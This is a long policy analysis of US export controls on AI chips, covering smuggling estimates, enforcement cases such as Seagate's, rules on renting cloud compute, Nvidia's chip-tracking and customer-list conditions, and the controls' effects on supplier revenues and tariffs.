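Published estimates of smuggling vary widely. In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. They relied on news reports and other indirect evidence. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved to find that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia products had reached China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20.

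The example server's price of $337,000, or about $42,000 per accelerator, allows a rough comparison of the two estimates. At that price, $1 billion buys about 24,000 accelerators, or 95,000 a year at the same pace. The newspaper's figure is a minimum, so it is fairly consistent with a central estimate of 140,000.

By the same conversion, the $510 million of diverted servers would hold about 12,000 accelerators, more than the low estimate for the whole of 2024. Either smuggling grew sharply in 2025 or that estimate is too low. Adding the Lui case, the December 2025 ring and the Florida shipments brings the total to about 25,000. If China received every server in the $2.5 billion order, the total would be about 72,000. The criminal charges cover conduct from 2023 to 2025, yet even the higher total is only about half the central estimate for a single year.

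### Why Seagate stayed when its rivals left

Seagate is a useful comparison because its rivals sold almost the same product. After an August 2020 rule restricted sales of foreign-made goods to Huawei, the other two makers of hard disk drives, Western Digital and Toshiba, promptly stopped selling to Huawei, while Seagate announced in September that it would continue. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023), Seagate committed 429 violations over about 13 months, involving 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion.

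Margin can't explain the difference between Seagate and Western Digital. Both had gross margins of about 27% in the year to mid-2021, although Western Digital also sold flash memory. Both also had billions of dollars of legal business to protect.

The companies seem to have read the rule differently. Seagate's chief executive, Dave Mosley, said the company had believed it was complying, according to Techyes. Applied Materials also relied on a convenient legal reading, but Seagate had an unusual warning because both its rivals had read the same rule and stopped.

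When its competitors stopped supplying Huawei, Seagate became Huawei's only source of drives, signed a three-year cooperation agreement and authorised more than $1 billion in credit for the company. The competitors' compliance had made it more profitable for Seagate to keep selling. This can happen in any concentrated market, and it gives regulators a reason to act quickly against the last seller. A server maker has less to gain from continuing to sell after others stop, because it has many more rivals.

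BIS said the $300 million penalty was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit on the sales, which puts that estimate below $150 million. But gross profit is the better measure for extra sales, and at a 27% margin Seagate's was about $298 million, almost equal to the fine. Seagate is also paying in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years, which reduces the penalty's present value to about $265 million at 5% interest. On those figures, Seagate could have roughly broken even on the sales even if it had been certain of getting caught. The real deterrent was the five-year export ban, which BIS suspended on condition that Seagate pays and completes its audits.

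### Thin profit, tempting premiums or sheer numbers

The theory that low profits leave no money for checks explains little of the public record. Supermicro had a compliance team, and a site visit costs very little compared with a $2.5 billion order. Prosecutors accuse the small sellers of knowing exactly where the goods were going, and if they did know, better checks on their buyers would not have told them anything new.

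Criminal cases, however, reveal little about neglect, because prosecutors must show that the defendant broke the law wilfully, and a reseller that never asked about its customer is hard to convict. Neglect is more likely to appear in BIS's civil cases, where the best-known example is TSMC, whose margins are among the highest in the chain. The claim that thin margins cause neglect remains largely untested for server makers and resellers.

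The premium on diverted goods better explains the small sellers' behavior, because their owners have little else to lose. But there is little direct evidence of large premiums. The Justice Department's announcements give the value of the goods more often than the sellers' profit, and the payments in the Florida case don't reveal a premium. In the Supermicro case, the extra money may have gone to the Southeast Asian buyer or the brokers.

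The number of sellers also affects who appears in court records. Suppose there are five chip designers and 5,000 resellers, and each has a 1% chance of diverting goods in a given year. On average, 50 resellers would do so each year, while one of the five designers would do so about once every 20 years. Resellers would then dominate the court records even though each was no more likely to divert goods than a designer. They are also harder to watch, since investigators can follow five companies closely but not 5,000.

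Measuring by value avoids some of this problem. The Lui case and the December 2025 ring together involved about $460 million of goods, while the Supermicro case involves between $510 million and $2.5 billion. Small sellers therefore account for roughly a sixth to a half of the value in the main cases. A regulator who focused on small resellers because they produce more cases would miss much of the traffic.

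Companies with similar margins can also have different compliance records. Dell's operating margin is about one percentage point above Supermicro's, and prosecutors have not publicly charged a Dell executive with diversion. Buyers may still have misled both companies. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, and its law minister said Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers.

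On balance, the premium and the number of sellers explain the small cases well, but neither explains the Supermicro case. Thin margins matter less directly than commonly assumed. They come with a crowded, loosely supervised layer of the market, where a dishonest buyer can keep trying sellers until one agrees.

### The Commerce Department's handling of the cases

The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the government looked, and former officials say it often didn't look hard. The dispute centres on Megaspeed. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

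Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to a report from Taiwan, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). In mid-November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it, Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. Nvidia's own list did not bind other suppliers.

Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects competing accounts of the inquiry. Unnamed officials told *The New York Times* that Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau. The staff declined a meeting, and hours later Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". The *Times* also reported that Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Singapore's government asked for help in September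 2025 and says it received little. Commerce says it has enforced its rules aggressively.

Other insiders made broader claims in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the report as saying that dozens of inquiries into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025 and that frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI. One source said Commerce cut back 50 or 60 investigations after meetings with Nvidia's leaders, according to Repocharts' *Lutnick Reportedly Blocked Nvidia Chip Smuggling Probes at Commerce* (2026). A spokesperson for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the claims "completely false".

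Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, sides with the insiders. Its *TIMELINE*, published on 1 December, presents the affair as Commerce's mishandling of a scandal. The document is advocacy against Lutnick, and the most serious allegations still rest on anonymous sources.

The charges against seventeen defendants don't settle the dispute, because the Justice Department can prosecute while Commerce neglects its own inquiries. If the insiders are right, that neglect would be a serious failure. Suppose BIS detects 30% of violations, but 50 of every 56 inquiries stall and only six lead to a penalty. The chance of punishment is then about 3%. A server maker with an 8% margin that faces only the maximum fine breaks even at 4%, so selling to a banned buyer would be profitable on average.

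### Selection bias in the enforcement record

Stalled inquiries are only one reason the record is incomplete. American investigators can arrest a reseller in California more easily than one in Malaysia, so foreign middlemen are probably underrepresented. Criminal cases mostly involve deliberate schemes that leave evidence, so careless companies tend to be missing. Large companies can also negotiate for years before a settlement becomes public, while an arrest makes news the same day. This makes large companies look more compliant than small ones, regardless of their profit margins.

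CBS's sources said the stalled inquiries involved foreign companies suspected of reselling chips, so completing the inquiries would mostly have added to the evidence against resellers. It would also have exposed what the suppliers knew. Investigators asked for Nvidia's sales records in the Megaspeed inquiry, and such records go unexamined when a case is dropped. Enforcement cases may therefore understate both how much resellers diverted and how many warnings richer companies overlooked.

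## Cloud companies and the checking of customers

A company that cannot buy an accelerator may still be able to rent one. Until November 2026, a Chinese AI developer could lawfully rent advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, although shipping the same chips to China required a licence. Renting does not require moving servers across borders, as smuggling does, because the cloud company only has to open an account.

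### Why renting was not exporting

American export law deals with things that cross a border. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. BIS treated software in much the same way, letting foreigners run a program on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

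Buying chips was much harder than renting them. Since November 2023 a company with its headquarters in China has needed a licence to obtain advanced chips anywhere in the world, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore could not buy a server there without one, but it could rent the same machine from a Singaporean company. The guidance did not restrict such rentals. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) stated that genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they had, and advised exporters to find out who ultimately owned their buyers.

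Unlike a server, which has a serial number and a location, a cloud customer is known to the provider by a company name, a means of payment and some network addresses. The provider knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but it normally doesn't look at what the customer computes. A Chinese company can also rent through a foreign subsidiary or a middleman that resells computing time, in which case the provider learns little from the name on the account.

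Chinese companies knew that this freedom might end. On 12 November, four days before BIS released its new rule, *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026) described their rush to secure computing capacity abroad.

### The licence for rented compute

In the November rule, BIS attached the new licence requirement to the chips and did not redefine renting as exporting. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power. If a data centre starts doing this after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the licence. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export.

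The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit equals about 333 of them, or 42 servers with eight chips each. Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers, those chips would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold for the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on models. A Chinese company below the limit could train small models or run finished ones but could not train a leading model there.

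BIS counts data centres joined by a network as one system, but it apparently does not add up separate providers. Ten unconnected companies could each rent 300 chips to the same Chinese customer, and none would see the other nine accounts. Training one model across the ten sites would be slow, but answering users' questions would work well enough.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social network. A customer can train a language model on chips it rented for recommendations, so the provider has to find out what the customer does as well as who it is. The requirement also does not seem to cover chips that never leave the United States. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without overturning it.

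Providers that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case and is taking comments on the rule until 19 January. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable and expects argument over them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes criticism of the drafting from a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

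### The Remote Access Security Act and two abandoned rules

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does not explicitly mention remote access. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, gives this gap as the reason for new legislation. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control remote use of an item when that use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists it with the Senate Banking Committee. On 30 November Nvidia was still urging Congress to pass such a law. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to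 reintroduce the bill.

The act would authorise controls but not require them, so a later administration could still drop the November rule. In practice, the act would mainly let BIS regulate the rental itself, including rentals of chips inside the United States.

Two earlier attempts would have required more of providers. In one, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would have collected names, addresses, payment details and network addresses, and reported foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. The department never finalized the proposal. Unlike the November 2026 rule, it would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own servers.

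The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put conditions on data centres before the chips arrived. It required a licence worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights of the most powerful closed models (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). Buyers in allied countries could avoid the licence, but for some transactions they had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to other countries. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that renting out access counted as passing them on. For shipments above 253 million TPP, about 7,000 B200s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export.

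A large operator could instead apply to become a "universal validated end user". According to *New BIS License Types*, a notice to exporters from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), one approval would have let the operator build data centres almost anywhere outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo, within limits on the computing power it placed in each region. BIS wanted applicants to show that they had physical, cyber and staff security, respected human rights and had no military ties. Only a company with a large compliance department could have managed the application easily.

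| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it requires of a provider, or would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification proposal, 2024 | Never took effect | Verify every foreign customer and report some AI training |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Repealed without enforcement | Get a licence, certify that chips and access stay in allied countries, or qualify as an approved operator |
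| Remote access rule, November 2026 | In force | Trace customers' owners and get a licence before supplying Chinese companies above the limit |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Nothing directly, but BIS could license remote access itself |
| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | A bill in Congress | Report suspected misuse if the provider chooses to |

The last and least strict bill, introduced by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspicious customers (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Because reporting would be voluntary, it would depend on providers' willingness to report their own paying customers.

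### What the checks would cost

Neither BIS nor the cloud companies have published figures for the cost of customer checks, so the estimate below rests on assumptions about three providers. The hyperscaler resembles Amazon Web Services in 2025. The large neocloud resembles CoreWeave at its pace in the third quarter of that year, and the small neocloud is hypothetical, with a similar margin. Each provider pays for a compliance department and spends $50,000 investigating each large customer.

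| | Hyperscaler | Large neocloud | Small neocloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $129 billion | $5.6 billion | $200 million |
| Operating profit | $45 billion | $208 million | $8 million |
| Compliance department | $100 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| Large customers investigated | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total cost of checks | $200 million | $15 million | $3 million |
| Share of sales | 0.16% | 0.27% | 1.5% |
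| Share of operating profit | 0.4% | 7% | 38% |

The hyperscaler would have to spend more than $3 billion a year to bear the same burden as the large neocloud. Most of the gap between them comes from margin, since their costs are fairly close as a share of sales. The gap between the two neoclouds comes entirely from size.

Even 7% understates the difficulty for CoreWeave, because its interest payments already exceed its operating profit and the checks add to the loss. Hyperscalers probably pay less than the table assumes, since they already screen customers for fraud and sanctions.

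Investigating a customer costs little compared with what that customer pays. If a B200 rents for $3 an hour, the 333 chips at the licence limit bring in about $8.8 million a year, and a $50,000 investigation takes 0.6% of that. Refusing the customer may cost far more. If the chips stand empty for two months, the provider loses about $1.5 million, thirty times the cost of the investigation, while still owing payments to its lenders. When chips are scarce, the provider can find a new customer sooner, but a neocloud in Southeast Asia that built its business on Chinese tenants might still have trouble replacing all of them by February.

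The hyperscalers have a different weakness. A neocloud with twenty customers can know each of them, but hyperscalers have far more accounts, and many of their customers resell the service. If the 12 million points cover all the Chinese customers in a data centre together, as BIS's word "aggregate" suggests, the provider cannot limit its checks to the 2,000 largest.

As with server makers, the burden as a share of profit matters most to providers short of cash, as heavily indebted neoclouds often are. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (Morgan Lewis, 2026), published in February before the rule, says the government already expected data centres to investigate customers in return for access to controlled chips.

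### Nvidia's conditions for neoclouds

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of Nvidia chips for BIS audits. It does not identify who is renting the chips.

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and customers can use it for free. The tool uses server data and communication delays to judge whether a chip is where it should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It also monitors the health of the machines and uses cryptography to check that a GPU is intact, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

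The delay in a chip's reply limits how far away the chip can be, because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets an answer within 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, since the signal makes a round trip. An answer from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by slowing its reply but cannot make it seem nearer. The cryptographic check is needed because the method works only if the answer comes from the right chip.

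Nvidia also promised to apply the November rule worldwide and to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. It is forming a national security team to assess products, services and customers. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's view that the programme departs from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

The check on users comes from a condition that Nvidia has not announced. Before Nvidia allocates any chips to neoclouds, they must give it a list of their customers and the capacity each one needs. The Information first reported this, and *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Nvidia can take chips back if a data centre runs late. Nvidia declined to comment. Some of these terms may have more to do with rationing scarce chips than with export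 law, since a seller in a shortage wants to know whether its buyers' demand is real.

### Why neoclouds accept the terms

A neocloud can't easily refuse the checks because it has nothing to rent out without accelerators, and Nvidia makes most of them. Suppose the small neocloud in the table plans to double its sales with new chips. At a 4% margin, the expansion would add $8 million a year to its operating profit, and the checks cost $3 million, so it would accept them to get the chips. Its lenders, who are counting on the growth, would probably insist.

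The thin margin also limits how carefully a provider will check its customers. It has to hand over some customer list, but the list can be careless or false. If Nvidia punishes a bad list by withholding chips for one year, skimping saves the provider $3 million and risks $8 million, so honest checks pay only if the chance of discovery is above 37.5%. If Nvidia withholds chips for five years, that threshold falls to 7.5%, ignoring interest. Nvidia therefore needs to withhold chips from cheating providers for a long time.

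While chips are scarce, enforcement costs Nvidia very little. Once the shortage ends, withholding 1,000 B200s would cost Nvidia about $25.6 million in gross profit, giving it much more reason to accept a doubtful list.

At least one server seller shows the same willingness. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company, has set up a hub in Malaysia, one of the five countries that now need licences. Richard Rudometkin, its head of global sales, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. One sales executive is slim evidence, but his reasoning is what one would expect from a firm that depends on a single supplier.

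### Nvidia's checks compared with a legal duty

A legal duty applies to a provider whatever chips it uses, and the provider can read the rule, comment on it and ask for a licence. Nvidia's terms on customer lists are private, and a neocloud that loses its allocation has no obvious way to appeal. But Nvidia can act in days and doesn't need proof that would satisfy a court. It can also insist on conditions in countries where American inspectors have little access. BIS depends on investigations, and former officials say many of those stalled in 2025.

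Nvidia can also compare customer lists from different providers. If ten neoclouds each list the same Chinese customer for 300 chips, only Nvidia has all ten lists. A legal duty would reveal this pattern only if providers reported their customers to a central register, which the November rule does not create.

Nvidia's financial interests are the most serious problem. It earns money whenever a neocloud buys its chips, and in some deals it has promised to pay for capacity that nobody rents, so refusing a Chinese tenant could cost it directly. Its record is also mixed, since it sold chips to Megaspeed until June 2025. However, liability under the November rule depends on knowledge, so Nvidia has accepted some legal risk by asking for customer lists, because having them will make it harder to claim ignorance later.

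The lists are also commercially valuable, because Nvidia can learn from them which developers are growing, how much compute they need and which neocloud serves them. Some of those developers may be designing chips to compete with Nvidia's. A European company that rents servers to train a confidential model may not want an American supplier to learn its plans, especially one that helps customers prepare for US government audits. The 2024 proposal would have collected more personal detail, but under a published rule that specified who could see it.

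Only neoclouds outside the United States have to install the tracking tool. American neoclouds and the hyperscalers are exempt, and some hyperscalers can replace Nvidia's accelerators with their own designs. The tool cannot track AMD's or Huawei's chips, and smugglers are unlikely to install it on stolen servers. Neoclouds that already own enough chips, or buy second-hand ones, have less to fear from losing an allocation.

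Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. At $32,000 each, 100,000 GPUs are worth $3.2 billion, less than 4% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia has made the tool open source, so outsiders can examine how it works, but they cannot tell which chips should be reporting and are not. To measure that gap, they would need to know how many GPUs Nvidia has sold to foreign neoclouds and how many of those report.

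## What the controls did to profits and rival suppliers

In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping accelerators to China, although it still held American licences to sell them there. In the quarter to October it had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). That was about 2% of its revenue. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, give or take 3%, with no data-centre compute sales to China, according to the summary of its filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That 3% margin is $3.9 billion, more than Nvidia sold in any quarter under the H200 licences.

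Before the controls, China accounted for 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. American rules and Chinese restrictions on buying each caused part of the decline, but Nvidia itself chose the November halt. Caixin interprets the halt as a sign of more cautious management after Huang's resignation. Huang's offer to return had just been rejected, but ABC News reported that the board reinstated him on 23 November, so the caution may not last.

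### China's share of sales

The companies count Chinese sales in different ways, so the shares below are only roughly comparable. Most are for financial years.

| Company | Before the October 2022 rules | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 20–25% | 19% | 9% |
| AMD | about 25% | 24% | – |
| ASML | about 15% | 36% | about a third of machine sales |
| Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | 28–31% | 37–43% | 30–34% |
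| Micron | about 11% | about 12% | – |

Samsung's accounts combine memory with phones and televisions, so its China share shows little about chips.

China accounted for a larger share of the toolmakers' sales two years after the first controls than before them. The rules covered only the more advanced machines, and Chinese chipmakers bought less advanced ones in bulk, partly because they expected tighter limits. ASML's share also rose because customers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, which let it fill older Chinese orders. The prospect of tighter rules can therefore raise sales in the short term, and some of the fall in China's share since 2024 is probably due to the end of that stockpiling. New rules threatened fairly modest losses by comparison. Applied Materials estimated in October 2025 that the Affiliates Rule would cost it about $600 million over the following year, around 2%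 of its sales, and BIS suspended the rule a month later.

China's share of Nvidia's 2024 sales is now given as 19%, up from the eighth that Nvidia reported at the time, because the company changed how it sorts sales. It used to sort them by billing address and now sorts them by the location of the customer's headquarters, as edgar.tools' *Segment Information* notes. The new figure therefore includes chips that Chinese companies buy for use in other countries.

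### Washington's limits and Beijing's

Nvidia's quarterly accounts make it possible to roughly separate the two governments' effects. The figures below are for customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong and cover all products.

| Period | Sales to Chinese customers | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | $9.7 billion | Washington required a licence for the H20 in April |
| May–July 2025 | $4.0 billion | Nvidia sold no H20s to China |
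| August 2025–January 2026 | $3.0 billion a quarter | Washington granted H20 licences |
| February–April 2026 | $4.6 billion | Washington granted a licence for some H200s |
| May–July 2026 | $7.9 billion | Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China |

US export controls caused the drop in the spring of 2025. Nvidia told investors that August that total H20 sales had fallen by $4 billion in one quarter. It had designed the chip for China and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could not cancel, which cut its gross margin for the quarter by about ten points. AMD's charge on the MI308, its own chip for China, was about $800 million, also roughly a tenth of one quarter's sales. Nvidia (2025) reports that it later recovered a little of its loss by selling about $650 million of H20s to a buyer that needed no licence.

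The charge explains about half of the fall in Nvidia's annual gross margin, from 75.0% to 71.1%. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* attributes the rest to the company's switch from Hopper systems to full data-centre systems built on Blackwell, the next generation of chips.

From August 2025, the Chinese government was the main obstacle to Nvidia's sales in China. Washington granted licences for the H20, and Nvidia thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of them in a single quarter if politics allowed. It sold about $60 million in all. Chinese restrictions also held back the H200 at first, and Nvidia (2026) reported a further charge of $0.4 billion.

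Beijing may only have been responding to years of American pressure. Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (CFR, 2025) argued that China had almost certainly refused the H20 as a bargaining move to get a better chip. But after Washington approved a much better one, Beijing kept restricting it for months. This counts against McGuire's reading, or at least suggests that Beijing also wanted to protect Huawei.

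Beijing's influence is clearer in memory chips. In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products, which no American rule had stopped Micron from selling.

The $7.9 billion in the last row is harder to explain. H200s made up less than $0.9 billion of it, and Washington allowed no other advanced accelerators into China. The rest must be graphics cards, networking and other uncontrolled products, plus chips that Chinese companies bought for use abroad. For example, the row would include chips sold to a Chinese server maker that supplies a data centre in Europe.

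### What economists have measured

The best-known study of suppliers' losses predates most of the AI boom. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors used supply-chain data to compare American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with companies that had no such customers.

The affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than the market's movements would predict, a loss of about $130 billion in market value. Their profitability, bank borrowing and employment also fell. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones that BIS had not listed. Crosignani's team found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with others in the United States or friendly countries.

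The comparison group makes this design stronger than a simple before-and-after count. The study is less useful here because of its period and the range of companies it covers. The suppliers came from many industries, few of which had enough demand to sell everything they could make. Share prices also reflect only what investors expected at the time, and Nvidia alone now earns more than $130 billion of operating profit in two quarters.

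Later work relies more on simulations and forecasts. In November 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that is critical of broad chip controls, simulated a complete break between American chipmakers and China. It estimated that the chipmakers would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year and that their research spending would fall by about a quarter. The current rules are much less restrictive than a complete break, and the loss would be that large only if the chipmakers could not sell the same output to other buyers.

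A cruder estimate for Nvidia assumes that Chinese customers would have kept spending $9.7 billion a quarter. Nvidia would then have sold them about $48 billion between May 2025 and July 2026, but it sold them $22 billion. The $26 billion gap is about 7% of its total revenue over those five quarters. This estimate may be too high, because some customers probably rushed to buy before April 2025, or too low, because Chinese demand would have grown. It also includes sales that Beijing stopped, and it measures lost Chinese sales rather than lost profit.

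### Orders from elsewhere

Between its 2025 and 2026 financial years, Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers fell by $5.4 billion and its sales to American customers rose by $72 billion. This alone doesn't prove that the American sales replaced the Chinese ones, since Nvidia might have gained the first without losing the second. The better evidence for replacement is that Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

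In August 2026, customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's sales doubling in the next financial year, but Nvidia expected growth of only about 70% because supply was limited. By November it had raised its forecast to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). While supply is limited, each chip Nvidia sells to China is one it can't sell to another customer.

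CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that when H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity it had reserved for the H200 to Vera Rubin, its newest generation, which American companies had already ordered. It also found that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more now than it did several years ago. Old accelerators normally get cheaper, so the increase is good evidence of a general shortage.

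The timing of a restriction matters more than the size of the market it closes. The H20 rule came after Nvidia had already built and ordered chips for a single market. With the H200, Nvidia could more easily stop production and use the factory time for something else, and the charge was about a tenth as large. Chipmakers that design a special product for a controlled market are the most exposed to a change in the rules.

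ASML, further up the chain, also recovered. Its sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% from a year earlier, as memory makers expanded, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026).

### From a 15% share to a 25% tariff

The U.S. government has twice asked for a share of the revenue from licensed chips. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and the MI308 in China. The government published no rule setting out the terms, and Nvidia told investors only that officials expected to receive 15% or more.

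Two laws cast doubt on whether the arrangement was legal. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters for that reason in 1998. The Export Control Reform Act also bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. A court might never have ruled on either point, because the companies with the clearest right to sue wanted the licences.

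The sums due were small, at less than $70 million in total. Fifteen per cent of Nvidia's $60 million in sales is $9 million. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, and 15% of that is $59 million. Neither company's sales figures show whether it paid.

The government structured the charge on the H200 differently. BIS requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country first. A presidential proclamation of January 2026 put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips as they arrive. The charge is therefore a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows, even though the chips then leave the country. The proclamation relies on a 1962 trade law that lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The H200s stay only long enough to be tested, so it is hard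 to see what threat their arrival poses.

If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised at most about $0.8 billion from the $2.4 billion of autumn sales and the smaller summer shipments. Nvidia recorded $11.8 billion of income tax in the quarter to July 2026 alone.

### Whether a share of the profit buys a licence

To see how the tariff changes each side's incentives, suppose an accelerator costs $7,500 to make and sells for $30,000 in either country, the American sale is exempt from the tariff, and Nvidia pays income tax at 16.5%, its rate in that quarter.

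| Per chip | Sold in the United States | Sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff | – | $7,500 |
| Nvidia's profit before income tax | $22,500 | $15,000 |
| Income tax | $3,700 | $2,500 |
| Government's total receipts | $3,700 | $10,000 |
| Nvidia's profit after tax | $18,800 | $12,500 |

The government has a reason to allow the Chinese sale because it collects nearly three times as much on it, but Nvidia earns a third less and has a reason to sell elsewhere. To make the two sales equally attractive, Nvidia would have to charge Chinese buyers $40,000, a third more. Nvidia has been unable to pass on any of the tariff, and it said in August that its H200 shipments lowered its gross margin. The tariff discourages sales while chips are scarce, so the decision to stop shipping in November made commercial sense, whatever part the scandal over Huang played in it.

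Once the shortage ends, Nvidia will want Chinese sales again even at the lower margin, and the tariff revenue will then give the government a reason to want them too. That revenue would be minor for the Treasury, however. If China bought $50 billion of chips a year, as Huang has estimated, the tariff would raise up to $12.5 billion, about a quarter of 1% of federal revenue.

The record doesn't suggest that Washington has allowed chip exports only for revenue. Soon after the 15% deal, reports emerged that Nvidia was preparing the B30A, a stronger chip for China based on its Blackwell design, as a Washington Examiner opinion piece against the deal noted. A government interested mainly in revenue would have approved the chip, but President Trump declined. Fortune (2025) described the H20 reversal as part of a trade truce with China, which is a more convincing motive. However, the government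 asked for 15% on one chip and later 25% on another with more than six times the processing power. Future buyers and sellers may reasonably conclude that permission to export a stronger chip costs more, which weakens the claim that the limits rest on security alone.

### What China can make for itself

Nvidia's lost sales matter for policy mainly if they helped a Chinese rival. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026) in Dossier, a partisan newsletter that treats the figure as proof that the controls backfired. That is growth of 60%, compared with 110% for Nvidia's data-centre sales in the year to October, and Huawei's $12 billion equals about ten days of those sales.

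The position differs at each step of production.

| Step | Chinese substitute | Where it stood at the latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Huawei's Ascend | Hundreds of thousands a year, and the best about a fifth as powerful as Nvidia's best |
| Foundry | SMIC | 7-nanometre chips, made on older lithography machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | ChangXin Memory, Huawei's own designs | Too little for the accelerators Huawei could otherwise build |
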